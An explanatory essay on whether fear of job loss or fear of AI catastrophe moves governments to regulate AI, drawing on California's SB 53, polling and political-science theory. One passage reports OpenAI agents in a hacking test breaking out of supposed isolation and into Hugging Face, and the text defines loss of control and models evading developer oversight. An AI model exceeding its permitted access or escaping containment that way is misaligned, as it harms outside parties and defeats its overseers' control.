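# Job loss or catastrophe: which concern moves governments to regulate AI, and how much delay regulation could achieve

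## Two concerns about AI and four things a state can do about it

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation is the set of laws and official rules that governments use to shape how companies build, sell and use AI systems. Two public worries push governments to write such rules. One is that AI will put people out of work, and the other is that it could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Both became common subjects of debate after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and each now has its own campaigners, who do not always want the same laws. Some rules would delay more powerful AI by months or years, while others would soften its effects or expose its dangers without changing when it arrives.

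### Building a model and deploying it

Both concerns involve general-purpose AI systems, meaning that the same software can write text, produce images, program a computer or operate one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make these systems. A developer sets up a neural network, which is made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength, and runs huge amounts of text, images or other data through it. When the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, so no one has to write the rules by hand. This process, called training, produces a very large file of numbers, and anyone with a copy of the file and enough computers can run the model.

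*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to build a model. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general models at a given time. An analysis by the California State Assembly uses the term in roughly that sense, for "the largest and most powerful" AI systems, but a statute needs a threshold that someone can check. California's SB 53, a September 2025 law (text in the AGORA archive as *California SB 53 September 2025*), sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to do that many, but ten thousand such chips would need about four months. Only an organisation with a great deal of money and hardware can reach the threshold, so the rule does not affect small companies.

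Compute is still only a proxy for capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from refining models after initial training and from letting them compute for longer when someone uses them. California's threshold counts the compute used to refine a model but not the compute used to run it.

To *deploy* a model is to let others use it. California's SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, excluding access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company may use a finished model internally for some time before releasing it to customers. SB 53 requires the largest developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. A ban on selling a model would not by itself stop the company from training it or using it to help build the next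 one.

### A call centre, a pathogen and an escape

The *job-loss concern* is the worry that AI will remove or degrade paid work faster than people can find other work. For example, Brink's Home Security used AI to cut its call volume by about two-thirds and reduced its call-centre workforce from about 800 people to 400, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Thousands of customer service workers face the axe as AI takes over* (2026), a Bloomberg story. The company did this without a mass firing. It moved some workers to other divisions, and most of the remaining reduction came from people leaving voluntarily. Commonwealth Bank of Australia shed hundreds of workers from its chat support line, many of them contractors at a site outside Johannesburg. These details matter politically because cutting jobs as people leave creates no dismissed workers to complain, and contractors in Johannesburg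 have no vote in Australia.

The overall effect of such cases is harder to determine. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, yet the Philippines, one of the industry's main centres, has continued to report growth. The causes of job cuts are also hard to establish. The hotel chain Hyatt, which uses AI to handle simple requests, dismissed 30% of its in-house support staff for the Americas but told the Los Angeles Times that AI had nothing to do with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, found no effect on total employment but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces disagreement about AI's future effect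 on jobs to two disputes, one over how fast AI will improve and firms will adopt it, and the other over how strongly and quickly it will create new jobs.

The *catastrophic-risk concern* is that advanced AI could cause mass death or permanent loss of human control, through misuse or through its own actions. An example of misuse is someone with no training in biology asking a model for expert-level laboratory instructions for making a dangerous virus. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help such a novice. It is uncertain how much that help would matter. An attacker also needs materials and equipment, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the strength of that barrier as difficult to assess.

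The other route is loss of control, which needs no malicious person. In this scenario, AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. The same experts, using evidence up to December 2025, judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this. Seven months later, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. The incident fell far short of a permanent loss of control, but because it happened during a test, no rule about products on sale would have covered it.

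Both routes appear in California's legal definition. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. That threshold is far below *existential risk*, the extreme case of catastrophic risk in which humanity dies out or irreversibly loses its future. Many people who campaign on catastrophe have this case chiefly in mind.

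The two harms arise at different stages. A call centre cuts staff because a deployed system works as its buyer hoped. A catastrophe could come from a system that works well for someone who uses it to do harm, or from one that malfunctions before its developer releases it.

### Four kinds of intervention

The mildest response is *adjustment aid*, which helps workers harmed by a technology without restricting it. Examples include retraining, unemployment benefits, and the 1988 US law that requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs.

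*Disclosure and audit duties* make developers report, test or submit to inspection without limiting what they build. Similarly, a listed company must publish accounts that an outside auditor has checked, but it can still make bad business decisions as long as it reports the results. SB 53 imposes duties of this kind without limiting the size of models. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, and all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

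*Deployment limits* restrict where people may use a technology, or whom it may replace. In 1949 New Jersey banned motorists from pumping their own petrol, citing fire safety. The ban kept station attendants in work there long after self-service had spread across most of the country. Meanwhile, manufacturers kept improving self-service pumps for use elsewhere.

*Development limits* apply at an earlier stage, restricting whether, when or at what scale anyone may build or research a technology. In the 1970s, the biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms organised a moratorium on some of their own experiments, and official research guidelines later prohibited certain experiments altogether. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists this episode alongside human cloning to argue that societies often hold back from valuable technologies.

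Some measures can fit more than one of these categories. Liability for harm forbids nothing, but a developer that fears a large court judgment may decide not to release a model, or not to train it. Licensing can limit deployment, for example by requiring permission to give medical advice with an AI system, or development, by requiring permission to train a system above a certain size.

The four kinds of intervention differ so much that the concern that produces more intervention may not be the one that produces the kind that slows advanced AI. A legislature could pass a dozen laws on retraining, layoff notices and the right to speak to a human agent without delaying the next frontier model at all, while one law capping training compute might delay it by years. TechTarget's *World leaders confront AI layoffs; more in store for contact centers* reports that in July 2026 several national, state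 and city governments were considering ways to slow the replacement of people by AI. Such rules would restrict how call centres use AI without limiting the training of new models.

Limits on deployment might still slow research indirectly, by reducing the money available for it, but opinions differ on whether they would. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, argue that a ban on deployment would at best succeed temporarily. Patient investors could keep funding research while they tried to get round the ban or turn opinion against it, and the temptation to lift it would grow as the unused systems became more powerful. When the ban ended, society would get all those systems at once, which would be more dangerous and raise unemployment more sharply than gradual release. This argument depends on investors being patient. If companies need current sales to pay for future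 training, a deployment limit could slow research.

### From worry to delay

Public concern about AI can delay a dangerous capability in five steps: people worry about AI, the issue becomes salient to them, they organise to press the government, the government passes a law, and the law delays the capability. The process can fail at any step.

*Salience* is how high people rank an issue against others, which is different from whether they tell pollsters it worries them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that the public ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment, although most people in various polls say that loss of control concerns them. Where salience is low, they argue, elites and institutions settle policy, and the technology lobby starts with an advantage. A *focusing event*, a sudden and visible harm that pushes an issue onto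 the political agenda, can change the ranking, but only if people hear of it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *We should have focused on AI risk communication for public*, uses the Hugging Face break-in to argue that hardly anyone is explaining AI risks to the broader public, though this is one observer's impression and isn't based on a survey.

Even a salient worry needs people to organise around it. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay in the Free Systems newsletter, distinguishes voter anxiety from backlash and hypothesises that backlash will come after unemployment has risen by two percentage points and the public has a clear story that AI is to blame. The two-point figure is an acknowledged guess. The second condition is hard to meet when employers shrink by attrition or, like Hyatt, deny that job losses are connected to AI.

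Pressure that reaches a legislature may still not produce a law. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have set up a regulatory framework to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The California State Assembly's analysis describes the bill that followed, SB 53, as much narrower and very light-touch. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 forum post, gives two more examples, a stalled AI bill in Britain and postponed provisions of the European Union's AI Act, and asks why public concern does not turn into legislation.

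A law may pass without delaying AI at all. *Delay* is how much later a capability arrives with a rule than it would have without one. Suppose a developer would have reached some capability in June 2028 and a rule holds it back until June 2029. The delay is twelve months. If the developer's researchers instead move with their funding to a country without the rule and reach the capability there in September 2028, the delay for the world is only three months. This movement of restricted work to places or firms that the rule does not reach is called *leakage*.

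Not every rule depends on every step in the chain, because officials have fears of their own. *AI's big messaging pivot*, a 2026 post on the Noahpinion blog, quotes press coverage of a reversal in the Trump administration's hands-off policy. The reversal began after the developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find security holes in software. According to the post, the administration was worried about misuse rather than jobs. Concern about catastrophic risk may therefore be able to move a government even while most voters are focused on other issues.

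### Rival expectations

Some people expect concern about job loss to lead governments to regulate AI. Goldhaber, in *Protectionism will Slow the Deployment of AI*, predicts that lawyers, writers, doctors and other professionals, who are close to political power and have now seen a chatbot attempt their jobs, will win rules that protect those jobs. The rules would be clumsy for safety purposes but would still slow AI.

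Others expect governments to regulate AI safety by default. They reason that governments usually regulate frightening new technologies, and that AI will become visibly more capable over years, so officials will have failures to study and reasons to tighten the rules. On this view, campaigners should worry more about the quality of regulation than about whether it happens.

People who fear that AI could cause human extinction disagree about whether to lead with that concern. Trippenbach and colleagues would put jobs and children first, because extinction performed worst in their test of messages. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that everyday economic grievances could draw people into the larger subject. Sterri and Skjelbred go much further. They would let automation run fast enough to provoke unrest, then use the anger of labour movements to secure an international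 ban on frontier research, a strategy they call ethically dubious. Soares rejects the indirect approach in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, arguing that audiences notice when speakers hide their real view, that elected officials have listened to the direct warning, and that remedies for lesser problems would not stop companies from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). If that last objection is right, a movement could win everything it asked for on jobs without gaining any delay.

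The bleakest forecast for both concerns came from a reader replying to *Protectionism will Slow the Deployment of AI*. Concentrated interests (a few people with large stakes, who can organise) normally beat diffuse interests (many people with small stakes, who rarely do), which should favour a threatened profession. But AI promises gains to nearly everyone, including people whose jobs it threatens, so the reader expected no coalition to form to block it. The reader also expected the United States to fear giving China the lead, and politicians to hesitate to cross large technology companies that donate to campaigns and control social media. The one exception the reader allowed was that the dangers of AI escaping human control might become politically important.

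## What the public fears, and how much it matters to them

By autumn 2026, most Americans told pollsters that they feared both job loss and catastrophe from AI. In an online Ipsos survey completed on 5 October, 84% of registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers and 62% thought it could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. Such answers take little effort to give and don't measure how much the issue matters to people. Pollsters therefore also ask people to rank AI against matters such as inflation and health care, and campaigners test which messages would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative. The results of these measures have moved separately, and they differ on which concern is stronger.

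### Two worries of similar size

Agreeing that AI might end humanity's future is a much bigger claim than calling AI a threat to workers, so the gap between 84% and 62% doesn't necessarily mean that voters fear job loss more. Most of the same voters also called foreign competition (74%), large corporations (73%) and illegal immigration (60%) threats to workers.

The gap closes when pollsters measure both concerns on the same scale. The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). Only about half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. *Most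 adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% in the same survey thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think the pace too fast (76% against 54%), but the parties hardly differed on protecting workers or on human control.

Which concern people rank higher depends on the options a survey gives them. Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* describes voters as leaning towards economic disruption as the greater concern when the alternative is AI falling out of human control. But when Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had people pick their top two concerns from a longer list, 44% picked safety and security and 35% picked the economy. Navigator's safety option combined cyberattacks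 and scams with dangerous weapons and a threat to humanity, so some of the people who chose it may have been worried about losing money. Travis M.'s *What’s scaring people about AI?* describes a study that separated 16 concerns. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control came out clearly ahead of the rest, which clustered together, and neither job loss nor extinction was among the top concerns.

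People also worry more about catastrophe caused by humans misusing AI than by AI acting on its own. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 52% worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order, though most of its respondents also worried that models would act on their own to harm people. A politician's warnings about catastrophe would therefore find a larger audience if they were about hackers and weapon-makers than if they were about autonomous AI.

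### Other people's jobs

Americans worry less about AI taking their own jobs than about its threat to workers in general. In June 2026 about half feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work, according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). In a YouGov survey of late 2024, which MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI* summarises, 72% were not concerned about losing their own job or having their hours cut. These figures don't show a trend, because the surveys were eighteen months apart and a household may contain several workers. But concern in both was far below the 84% who see a threat to American workers in general. The study of 16 concerns found the same pattern across AI harms of all kinds. In that study, 55% of participants were highly concerned about effects on society, and only 2.4% were more worried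 about themselves than about society.

The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 63% expected fewer American jobs, with no significant change since the previous September. Much of the rise may therefore have come in the middle of 2025, but this is a guess because the two pollsters worded their questions differently. A YouGov poll also found that the share who thought AI would cut jobs in their own industry had fallen since March 2025, even as more people came to expect AI to harm society.

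People who expect AI to take other people's jobs may regret the damage and support a remedy, but they have nothing of their own to defend. The half who fear for their own household are more likely to press the government to act. That worry was more common among Democrats (61%) than Republicans (47%). According to the Star's report, the Democratic Party attracts more college graduates.

### Whether fear of losing control has faded

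One online post reports that public concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36%. In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues reported that it was steady at around 60%. The numbers most likely differ because they come from different questions.

Ipsos has mostly asked what AI *could* do. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) gives an early result, and the October 2026 poll used similar wording. In *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), Ipsos asked whether AI would have unpredictable consequences that people could not ultimately control. YouGov instead asks how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race. It asked 20,810 adults in April 2023, as YouGov reported that month, and repeated the question that November (YouGov, 2023) and in the late-2024 survey.

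| Date | What respondents agreed with or worried about | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI ending the human race (very or somewhat concerned) | 46% | YouGov |
| May 2023 | AI could threaten civilisation | 61% | Reuters |
| November 2023 | AI ending the human race | 43% | YouGov |
| Late 2024 | AI ending the human race | 36% | MarketingProfs |
| August 2025 | AI will have consequences people cannot control | 67% | Ipsos |
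| September 2026 | Future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| October 2026 | AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future | 62% | Reuters |

Both of the post's numbers appear in the table, but the 36% came first, so if these are the figures behind the post, the fall it reports did not happen. The questions also differ greatly in severity, because consequences that nobody can control could mean anything from a market crash to extinction.

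The share of people who told YouGov they were worried about extinction fell ten points between April 2023 and late 2024, then recovered, rising again after March 2025. By September 2026 it had reached 61% among liberals, up from 42% in 2023, but had barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The Ipsos questions, where agreement held steady at about 60%, did not capture much of this change. People readily agree that a disaster is possible, so that figure can stay the same while their level of worry changes.

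In a September 2026 survey for Politico, 17% of the 2,064 respondents thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). A headline could accurately describe either 37% or 63% of the sample as fearful, depending on whether it included those who saw a moderate risk.

Worry may also be rising in Britain. YouGov's survey *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of public warnings about AI in September 2026, so it may have caught a temporary reaction. Later polls would be needed to show whether the increase lasted.

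### A rank that tripled in ten months

The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

In December 2025, only 7% of Americans put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, according to Navigator Research. That share was 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, the largest rise of any issue on Navigator's list that year. By then AI was level with crime and taxes, but still far behind inflation and the cost of living (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and health care (41%).

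Most of that increase came in two months, as one would expect if one or more focusing events had caused it. OpenAI had disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in, an Anthropic researcher had resigned in public with a warning about extinction, and the heads of large AI companies were calling for a slowdown. In an Ipsos survey that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news of those calls, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. That makes it harder to argue that the public has heard nothing of the risk. The timing suggests that these events raised concern but doesn't prove it, because campaigning for the November midterm elections was also under way, and candidates were arguing about data centres, which annoy people living nearby for reasons unrelated to extinction.

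A list of issues also captures the two concerns unequally. People who fear losing their job to AI can choose "jobs and the economy", which doesn't show the pollster that AI was the reason, but people who fear that AI will kill everyone can only choose "AI". Navigator's 21% therefore probably understates the political weight of the job-loss concern, and fear of catastrophe may explain more of a rise in the AI item than the wider polling on worry would suggest. Nobody has published a ranking that separates the two concerns.

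A voter who does rank AI highly has no obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of how President Trump was handling the issue. In an earlier CBS News poll, majorities at every age and education level doubted that government policy would ensure AI was used appropriately.

Democrats and Republicans may be starting to diverge on how serious they consider the risks of AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats call the risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. But majorities of both parties supported stricter regulation, at least in principle, in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll (80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans).

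### What people say would move them

The closest evidence on willingness to act is a message test that Trippenbach and colleagues ran on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each of 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

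This technique is called maximum difference scaling. People who rate messages one at a time tend to give high marks to all of them, and forcing a choice prevents that. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the test, so the researchers could place all 18 on a single scale by how often people picked each as best or worst.

Jobs came first when the researchers averaged the messages' scores by theme. The three messages about children also scored well, and more consistently than those about jobs. Messages about weapons of mass destruction drew modest interest, and those about existential risk came last.

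That ranking deserves some caution. The scale measures only which messages people preferred to others, so a warning about extinction could rank last and still persuade people, and even a top-ranked warning about jobs might persuade no one. Each theme also had only three messages, so one message could change its score a lot. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, about a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was zero, and the other two were about as likely to be picked best as worst. Different extinction messages might also have scored better.

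The paper's abstract also overstates the result by calling existential risk the lowest-performing theme in all demographic groups. In the detailed findings, it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, and worst or second-worst in most other groups. Some messages about catastrophe did succeed: those about weapons of mass destruction did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. A campaign about AI-assisted bioweapons might therefore reach conservatives whom a campaign about superintelligence would not. The authors work for organisations that campaign or want to mobilise the public on AI, and they designed the test to find a usable message, which is a reason for someone with no stake in the answer to repeat the test.

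The most serious limitation is that respondents only clicked on the text they found most compelling, and nobody checked whether they signed anything or wrote to anyone afterwards. The paper's focus groups also raise doubts about the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. If that attitude is common, concern about jobs may lead many people to retrain but produce little legislation, and any legislation may be adjustment aid. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota whom the Associated Press interviewed about the AP-NORC poll, named job losses, including his own, as his main concern. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, then said there wasn't really anything he could do to control where AI was going.

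Searching the web takes at least a little effort, and few people searched for either job loss or extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the well-publicised warnings of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. Participants in the focus groups kept returning to his case and to that of another boy, Sewell Setzer. In June 2025, a five-country survey by the Seismic Foundation, where two of the researchers work, had already found slightly more people concerned about AI's effect on relationships (60%) than on jobs (57%). Concern about harm to children may therefore do more to get a first AI law passed than job loss or extinction, which dominate the expert debate, though a law about companion chatbots would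 not delay a frontier model.

### Why a warning of extinction might fall flat

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the weak response psychologically. People reminded of their own death tend to defend themselves by clinging to their existing view of the world and dismissing the message, which psychologists call terror management. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development sounds unrealistic. And they remember and engage with information more readily when they can relate it to their own lives, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The nearest reference points are films, which make the subject seem like entertainment.

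Research supports each of these effects, but most of it is on other subjects. The message test did not vary how strongly a message evoked death or how much it relied on exponential growth, so it cannot show which explanation, if any, is right. People may also dislike seeing AI compared with other dangers. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* considers why the comparison put some respondents off. They may have thought the other dangers were more important or found the comparison hard to believe, but they could still think AI is a large risk in absolute terms.

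Nuclear weapons are hard to square with the psychological account, because campaigners did rouse the public against a threat of mass death. Trippenbach and colleagues raise the case themselves, citing *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that changed opinion. They answer that the threat was not abstract to audiences, who knew about Hiroshima and in many cases remembered bombed cities. That is plausible, but it implies that extinction messages may not stay weak. Real incidents could make the threat from AI concrete too, and the message test took place nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Its ranking reflects public opinion in October 2025, when fewer than one in ten Americans placed AI among the top five issues.

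Some critics complain that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or as a benefit. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Throughout the experiments, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

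Greater worry about one of the two concerns, then, does not seem to reduce worry about the other. The CBS News poll supports this, since people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects. But the experiments measured concern shortly after people read a headline, and political attention is scarcer than concern. Legislatures have limited time, and voters who can name only five issues have to leave some out. The Zurich result removes one objection to campaigning on extinction, but it does not show that both causes could rise up the political agenda together.

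### Slower, safer, and under whose authority

Most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly, and few want to end it. In the September Ipsos survey, 55% said slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 30% would stop work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In Politico's survey, 48% favoured a pause and 31% favoured carrying on. These polls show substantial support for measures that would directly delay AI development, unlike retraining or layoff notices.

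Competition with China complicates public opinion on AI. Asked to choose between developing AI safely and staying ahead of the rest of the world, 73% of Americans in the Ipsos survey chose safety and 23% chose staying ahead. But CBS News found that most people think the United States needs to develop AI and must do so faster than China. A president could therefore cite polling to support or oppose regulation.

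Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, avoided some of these problems of wording by using a conjoint experiment. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents saw pairs of hypothetical regulations and chose one from each pair. The regulations varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because respondents chose between whole packages, the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected the choice without asking about it directly.

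Respondents cared most about safety. Proposals that put it first won 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, roughly 56% against 44%. The preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were about a quarter of that size. Respondents in every country favoured safety, although in China the result fell just short of statistical significance. They also favoured it whether the proposals dealt with AI in the workplace, in policing or in war. Left-right ideology made no difference, but respondents who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally favoured safety more strongly.

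Respondents had no clear preference for government over companies being in charge of AI in the workplace, but they wanted government in charge in policing and war. Support for regulating AI did not vary significantly by occupation. Highly educated, high-income respondents in managerial or professional jobs had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than everyone else. That is some evidence against Goldhaber's prediction that threatened professionals will lead the demand for rules. However, these respondents were judging the general aims of regulation, and a lawyer who likes innovation in general may still object to a chatbot that practises law.

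The study is also limited because respondents could choose options without giving up cheaper services or accepting a lead for a rival country, and they could take "safety" to mean protection from a biased hiring tool as easily as from extinction. The results are still discouraging for anyone hoping to prevent leakage through international rules. Support for such rules was weakest in the United States and China, the two countries where a limit on development would matter most. Americans had no clear preference between international and national rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules.

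## How worry becomes political pressure

Governments ignore many worries that most voters share. Whether a government acts depends partly on who organises, and partly on whether lawmakers are paying attention when someone has a proposal ready. Political scientists developed theories of both by studying other subjects, including trade unions, transport policy and oil spills.

### Who bothers to organise

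The economist Mancur Olson set out the problem of organising in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A law that helps a group helps all its members, including those who did nothing to get it passed, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others. Small groups can overcome this because each member has a lot to gain and the others notice who is shirking. Large groups usually need to compel people to contribute or reward them for joining. A union may collect dues as a condition of the job, and a professional association may offer its members insurance.

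Suppose a rule stops companies from replacing a certain kind of worker with AI. It saves 50,000 workers $40,000 each and costs 300 million consumers $10 each in higher prices. The workers gain $2 billion and the consumers lose $3 billion, so the country is $1 billion worse off. But a worker with $40,000 at stake has good reason to attend meetings, write to a senator and vote on this issue alone. If every worker gives 1% of the gain, the campaign has $20 million. Consumers giving 1% of their loss would raise $30 million, but most of them will never hear of the rule, and collecting ten cents from each would cost more than ten cents.

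The political scientist James Q. Wilson extended this reasoning in *Political Organizations* (1973) and *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He sorted policies by whether their benefits go to a few people or many, and whether their costs fall on a few or many. The case above is an example of what he called *client politics*, in which a few people gain and everyone else pays a little without noticing. In *entrepreneurial politics*, a rule gives many people a small benefit at the expense of a few firms, which fight it hard. Such a rule needs a skilled campaigner to act for people who haven't organised, as Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s. If both sides have large stakes, they fight and bargain (*interest-group politics*), and if neither does, the outcome depends on general opinion (*majoritarian politics*).

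A limit on training frontier models is a case of entrepreneurial politics, because everyone would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe while a handful of companies would bear most of the direct cost. Protecting one licensed profession from AI is closer to client politics. Protecting workers in general is harder than either, because the people at risk are scattered across hundreds of occupations and many don't know they are at risk, while AI companies hope to sell to every employer. On this reasoning, well-organised occupations should win limits on deployment long before anyone wins a limit on development.

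### Windows and shocks

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) examines why an idea that has circulated for years suddenly becomes law. Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, and described three largely independent streams: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists draft, and politics, meaning elections and the national mood. When a crisis or a new administration opens a *policy window*, someone has to attach a finished proposal to the problem before attention moves on.

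People worried about catastrophe have spent years drafting proposals for model tests, incident reports and compute thresholds, some of which California used in SB 53. They have lacked a problem that officials could see. Anyone can understand job loss, but many of the proposals for dealing with it, such as retraining and unemployment insurance, are decades old and were never meant to slow a technology.

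Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines the shocks that create opportunities for policy change. It defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or suggests greater harm to come, with the harm concentrated in a definable place or community. The public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time. Birkland found that such events change policy mainly when an organised group is ready to use them. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

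The Hugging Face break-in fits most of this definition, since it was sudden and suggested that worse could happen. But it left no harmed community or bereaved families to testify. Job loss seldom produces a focusing event. If a large employer dismissed 20,000 people in one morning and said AI was the reason, that would probably count, but a slow fall in hiring would not.

### Protection for professionals, or safety by default

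Goldhaber expected client politics. The measures he listed in *Protectionism will Slow the Deployment of AI* include banning AI from certain professions, extending occupational licensing, making developers liable for what their models do, and licensing development itself. He did not expect politicians to give job protection as the reason, and thought they might instead cite bad medical advice or what children could see. If he is right, the text of a law will not reliably show which concern produced it.

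The reader who replied that AI's gains are too broad for a blocking coalition to form seems to have underrated Olson's problem. Cheaper contracts don't make up for a lawyer's lost salary, and people who save a little on them won't lobby for them. The reader's point about technology companies is stronger, because those companies have concentrated interests too. Competition with China also gives them an argument that appeals to politicians with no stake in the industry.

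Another reply was that greatly slowing AI in the United States would take new federal laws, and therefore the support of the House, the Senate, the president, the courts and the officials who enforce the rules. The industry could block meaningful change by winning over any one of them. Goldhaber answered that agencies can stretch powers they already have, as one did when it halted evictions during the COVID pandemic. That precedent is evidence for both sides. The eviction ban lasted for most of a year, but the Supreme Court ended it in August 2021 because Congress had not authorised it.

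Goldhaber also conceded that rivalry with China might shape the result. Large companies could continue military research while tacitly agreeing not to deploy AI that would replace lawyers. This would protect lawyers' jobs, and frontier research would lose little except some revenue.

The forecaster Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that safety regulation would come more or less by default. He pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI, the British government's AI safety summit, congressional hearings and the statement on extinction signed by leading scientists. These came while AI was still fairly harmless and had barely affected the economy. Barnett thought the timing showed that new language models had prompted them more than campaigners had. He gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt safety rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the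 most powerful models. Either rigorously testing a model in a simulation or questioning it with a separate model that detects lies would count. The word "sensible" leaves room to argue over whether the forecast has come true.

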